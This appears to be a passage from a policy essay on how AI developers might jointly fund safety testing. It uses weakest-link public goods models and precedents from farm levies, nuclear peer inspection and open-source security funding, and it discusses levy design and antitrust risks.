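A large developer may want to pay a smaller rival's share of safety testing. Suppose the large developer has 10 units of money and the small one has 2. Each developer's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the common level of safety, which equals the lower of the two amounts they spend on testing.

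| What the large developer does | Spent on the small developer's testing | Common level of safety | Large developer's payoff | Small developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for its own testing | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Gives the small developer 2 in cash | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Pays for all of the small developer's testing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

In the last row, the small developer pays nothing. The large developer likes this outcome best because spending more on its own testing would achieve nothing while the small developer stayed at 1.

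The equations come from *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), which is about rich and poor countries. With these payoffs, a gift helps the donor only if the poorer side has less than a third of the total money. Above that share, the donor gives up more than it gets back in safety. An outright gift therefore makes most sense between very unequal developers.

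Lei and colleagues also tested whether the form of help matters, using 140 students in New Zealand. They paired a richer player with a poorer one for 30 rounds and chose the numbers so that, in theory, giving cash to the poorer player and paying directly for the public good would produce the same result. Direct payment produced more of the public good when the richer player had 8.25 units and the poorer one 1.75, but cash produced more when the split was 6.25 to 3.75. Players generally provided too little under either form. If this carries over to AI at all, a large company should give a very small one finished tests and expert time, and give a middle-sized one cash to spend itself.

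The opposite advice applies to test design. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, show that when only the best effort counts and two countries differ only in wealth, moving money from the richer country to the poorer one reduces the public good and leaves the donor worse off. By this reasoning, the strongest team should write the virology test, and the transfers should pay for other developers to run it.

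AI fits the weakest-link case better for some dangers than for others. Someone planning a cyberattack can pick whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards, so a small developer's lapse can undo a large developer's precautions. But a model too weak to help an attacker adds little risk, however badly its developer tests it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the level of danger depends on the most advanced firm, so paying for a distant follower's tests would not reduce it. A large developer also has less reason to help if a better-tested rival starts to take its customers.

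Another remedy is a legal standard of care with liability for those who fall below it, which Varian finds can bring every party up to the best common level. For a small developer that can't afford to meet the standard, this works only if someone also lowers the cost.

### Farmers, nuclear plants and free software

Other industries have tried several of these rules. Their experience applies to AI only by analogy.

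American farmers pay compulsory levies, called check-offs, for research and for advertising such as the "Got milk?" campaign. The name comes from the box that producers once ticked to take part, according to *Got Agricultural Research and Promotion Programs* (2018), a summary by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress. Farm groups later asked for federal law to make payment compulsory, partly so that everyone who benefited would contribute. Producers or others in the trade pay a small amount on each unit sold. A board of industry representatives spends the money and repays the government for supervising the board.

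GAO counted 22 of these programmes. They collected more than $885 million in 2016, according to Feedstuffs' *USDA could further enhance checkoff program integrity*. That averages about $40 million per programme, more than three times the total the AI Safety Fund has raised. The law requires an independent economic evaluation every five years, and Feedstuffs reports that the results have generally been positive. Those results deserve some caution, because GAO found that the supervising agency had no criteria for judging the evaluations' methods and did not consistently record its reviews of them.

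Levies solve non-payment but not disagreement over what to buy. National Taxpayers Union's *Nearly $1 Billion in Mandatory Fees on Agricultural Producers*, a critical account, points out that producers bear the cost even where the first buyer of their crop collects the levy. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a levy for mushroom advertising after a large grower, United Foods, refused to pay. The company wanted to tell shoppers that its own mushrooms were better, and objected to funding adverts that promoted everyone's. A leading AI developer with a reputation for careful testing might similarly object to funding a shared test that lets any rival claim to be safe.

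The nuclear industry is the closest precedent for the weakest-link case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because another accident at any plant could have closed them all. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant roughly every two years and give it a confidential grade, which affects the plant's insurance premiums. Around 2010, the institute's budget was about $100 million a year, or roughly $1 million per reactor, and most of it came from members' dues.

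The country has had no comparable reactor accident since, and plants went from producing less than 60 percent of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90 percent in the 2000s. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because the government regulator also became stricter over those years. Peer inspections also missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years, until workers found it in 2002.

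AI lacks two features of the nuclear case. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer who helped another company's plant was not helping a competitor for the same customers. A regulator could also shut a plant down, which gave utilities some reason to follow the institute's private advice. AI developers would be advising direct rivals, and a developer that ignored the advice might face no penalty.

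Open-source security was at first funded by voluntary donations. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption program that much of the web relied on. The flaw let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. Some of the world's richest companies used OpenSSL, yet the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

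Within weeks, the Linux Foundation had persuaded about a dozen large technology companies to promise $100,000 a year each for three years. The money funded the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for full-time work on OpenSSL and an audit of its code. The companies could easily have afforded to pay earlier. Probably each had assumed that someone else was looking after the program, and then a public disaster made it embarrassing not to help.

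The money went to the weakness that everyone knew about by then. In December 2021, a similarly serious flaw was disclosed in Log4j, another widely used free program maintained by volunteers. Donations after a disaster can rescue one project but still leave nobody responsible for finding the next one that needs help. AI tests need regular updating, so a steady income would be worth more to them than a large donation after a scandal.

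### Proposals for AI

Recent proposals and laws for AI use several of the six rules, though seldom for tests that small developers can run.

Donations already pay for the AI Safety Fund, and there are plans for public funding too. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended public investment, through the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, in places to test AI systems under realistic conditions, but it didn't specify an amount. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute if the state funds it. The cluster could help small developers with the cost of running tests.

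Illinois comes closest to a levy, since its largest developers share the state's administrative costs, but the money pays for supervising those developers. In Europe, smaller signatories of the code may ask the AI Office for help. This resembles the direct assistance in the weakest-link example, except that a public office provides it and no large developer has to pay.

A levy to fund tests that anyone may use could be small. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise about $65 million a year from Anthropic at its August 2026 rate of sales, more than five times the AI Safety Fund's total. A start-up with sales of $5 million would pay $5,000.

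### Could a levy entrench the large developers?

The usual objection to charging everyone is that large companies can absorb the cost and small ones cannot. A levy strictly proportional to revenue takes the same fraction from both, so the main danger to small companies may be the paperwork rather than the payment. If reporting costs every developer $50,000 a year, that is 1 percent of the start-up's sales and less than a millionth of Anthropic's.

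An exemption solves this but creates a threshold. Suppose a developer owes the levy on all its revenue once that revenue passes $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law. Crossing the threshold then triggers a bill of $500,000, so a company just below it has a reason to stay there. Charging the levy only on revenue above $500 million removes this sudden increase.

The choice of what to tax can also favour one kind of developer. A levy on revenue misses a company that gives its model away, even if the model is capable and widely used, and a company such as Google could argue over which of its sales come from AI. A levy on computing covers both, but it falls heavily on a start-up that is training its first model and has nothing to sell. It also favours developers that reach the same capability with less computing, including those that distil a rival's model.

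Control of the suite is a more serious worry than its price. If the companies that pay the most also choose the tests, they can favour dangers their own models handle well, or require equipment only they have. Customers and regulators may then treat passing the suite as a condition of entering the market. The farm boards illustrate the risk, because industry representatives decide how to spend the money. Giving small developers and outside experts seats on the board would help, as would publishing the reasons for each test, but large companies could still supply most of the expertise.

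A levy's effect on small developers also depends on whether customers already demand evidence of testing. If hospitals or banks do, a small developer without a shared suite would have to spend 10 on a suite worth 3 to it, and would probably give up on those customers. With a shared suite, it could sell to them after paying a levy of 0.5 or 1.5. If no customers demand such evidence, the levy only adds to the developer's costs.

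### Competitors who pay together

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but paying jointly for a test does not by itself restrain trade. Since 1984, a federal statute has required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and it limits the damages owed by groups that notified the government beforehand. Later amendments extended similar protection to standard-setting bodies.

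Joint funding can do harm when companies agree on more than how to share the bill. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay the equipment instead of developing it. The companies settled without admitting this. AI developers could similarly agree not to test for anything beyond what the shared suite covers. Each would save money, and no rival could win customers by being more careful. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when spillovers are small, firms that set their research jointly do less of it than firms that decide separately.

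The other danger is shutting developers out. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association that had refused to give its burner a seal of approval. Gas companies would not supply gas to burners without the seal, and the maker claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests. An AI consortium that withheld its grade from a small developer could face the same complaint if important customers bought only graded models. Membership fees are therefore legally riskier than they look in the worked example, where developers paid to avoid being shut out.

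A consortium can reduce both risks by leaving members free to run further tests, offering its grade to outsiders on the same terms, and not discussing prices or release dates at its meetings. An agreement to delay every model that fails a test is harder to defend because it limits what competitors sell, even if the reason is safety. A legislature can impose such a rule directly, so that the companies don't need to agree on one.
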